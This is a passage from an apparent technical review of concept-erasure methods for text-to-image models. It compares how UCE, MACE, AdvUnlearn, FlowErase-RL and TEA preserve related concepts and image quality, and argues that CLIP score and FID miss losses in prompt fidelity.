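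On prompts for concepts that erasure should have left intact, the original model scored 77.6, UCE 74.3, AdvUnlearn 68.6 and MACE 67.9. All three drops from the original were statistically significant. The sample covers neighbours of only four erased concepts (cat, goat, goldfish and Van Gogh).

The ranking changes when the question is whether a similar-looking object was present. The original model scored 89.0, AdvUnlearn 83.1, UCE 80.3 and MACE 67.1. AdvUnlearn kept the object slightly more often than UCE but lost more of the prompt overall, as we would expect if editing the encoder also damaged its handling of words for colours, places and actions. The evidence is weak, though, because the object questions cover only similar-looking objects, while the overall score includes the other relationships.

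#### Distorted images and attempts to protect neighbours

Erasing one concept can leave images of related concepts recognisable but distorted. Amara and colleagues scored images for visible distortions using a model trained on human ratings, where higher scores mean cleaner images. After they erased "cat", the score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 for UCE, 73.5 for MACE and 74.6 for AdvUnlearn. UCE had preserved similar-looking objects best, but its images were no cleaner than those of the other methods. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of images also preferred the original model to UCE for overall quality and lack of distortion. Their preference was weaker when they judged how well the images matched the prompt.

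Adding tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to preserve improved images of them but didn't restore the original quality. It also brought back the erased cat concept, more strongly with each neighbouring concept added. This is consistent with the limit that Wang and colleagues proved.

Images of similar-looking objects scored higher for cleanliness after erasing a concept along with its synonyms (78.3) than after erasing one concept alone (71.9) or unrelated concepts together (71.4). This is encouraging for edits that target a landmark's descriptions as well as its name, but the test used a CLIP-based generator and single words or short phrases.

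### What CLIP score misses

The test with several erased objects gives the clearest evidence that CLIP score is a poor measure of prompt fidelity. Erasing five objects with FlowErase-RL reduced the model's accuracy on the others by 29%, but lowered its CLIP score on MS-COCO captions by only 0.88 points. DVE reduced accuracy on the others by 81% and lowered the CLIP score by only 0.94 points. Most MS-COCO captions don't mention a chain saw or a French horn, so an edit can ruin the model's images of both with little effect on the average score.

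FID can be even more misleading. DVE's FID was 23.68, far better than the unedited model's 43.55, although the edited model had lost most of the other objects. Its images may have become more like photographs in general while often showing the wrong thing.

A small average loss is also ambiguous. TEA's loss of 1.12 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 could mean that every image matches its caption slightly less well, or that a tenth of the images omit something important and lose about 11 points each. The second would matter much more to a user.

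*FlowErase-RL* rewards images for their CLIP score during training, and some of its training prompts come from MS-COCO. The rise in that score from 31.33 to 32.57 on MS-COCO captions therefore isn't independent evidence that erasure improved the generator.

#### Prompts that CLIP can't judge

A CLIP model reads at most 77 tokens, including two that mark the start and end of the text. MS-COCO captions are about ten words long, so this limit doesn't affect the published CLIP scores, but those scores don't measure fidelity to long prompts. Testing on long prompts wouldn't fix this, because CLIP would ignore everything past its limit. If a prompt filled T5's 256 positions in FLUX, CLIP would miss roughly two-thirds of the text, and an edited generator could omit every object in the second half without lowering its score.

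Even for short prompts, CLIP is also a weak measure of word order, relations and counts. Given the prompt "a cat chasing a dog", it may score a picture of a dog chasing a cat nearly as high as a correct one.

Developers adopted T5 and language-model encoders partly to convey these things. T5 did better than CLIP on complex prompts in the experiment by Wang, Ge and colleagues. If an edit to T5 destroyed that advantage but left the nouns intact, CLIP score might hardly change. CLIP score is therefore least reliable for the generators where the choice between encoder and backbone is hardest.

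Two existing benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, would measure these losses better. GenEval uses short prompts, while DPG-Bench uses long, detailed ones and scores images by answers to questions about them. Running both on Stable Diffusion 3.5 before and after TEA, and after a backbone edit that blocks the same share of attacks, would show how much prompt fidelity each edit loses. If the encoder edit lost much more on DPG-Bench than on GenEval, its errors would be building up over long prompts. If the backbone edit lost about as much on one as on the other, the damage would more likely lie in how the generator draws things.
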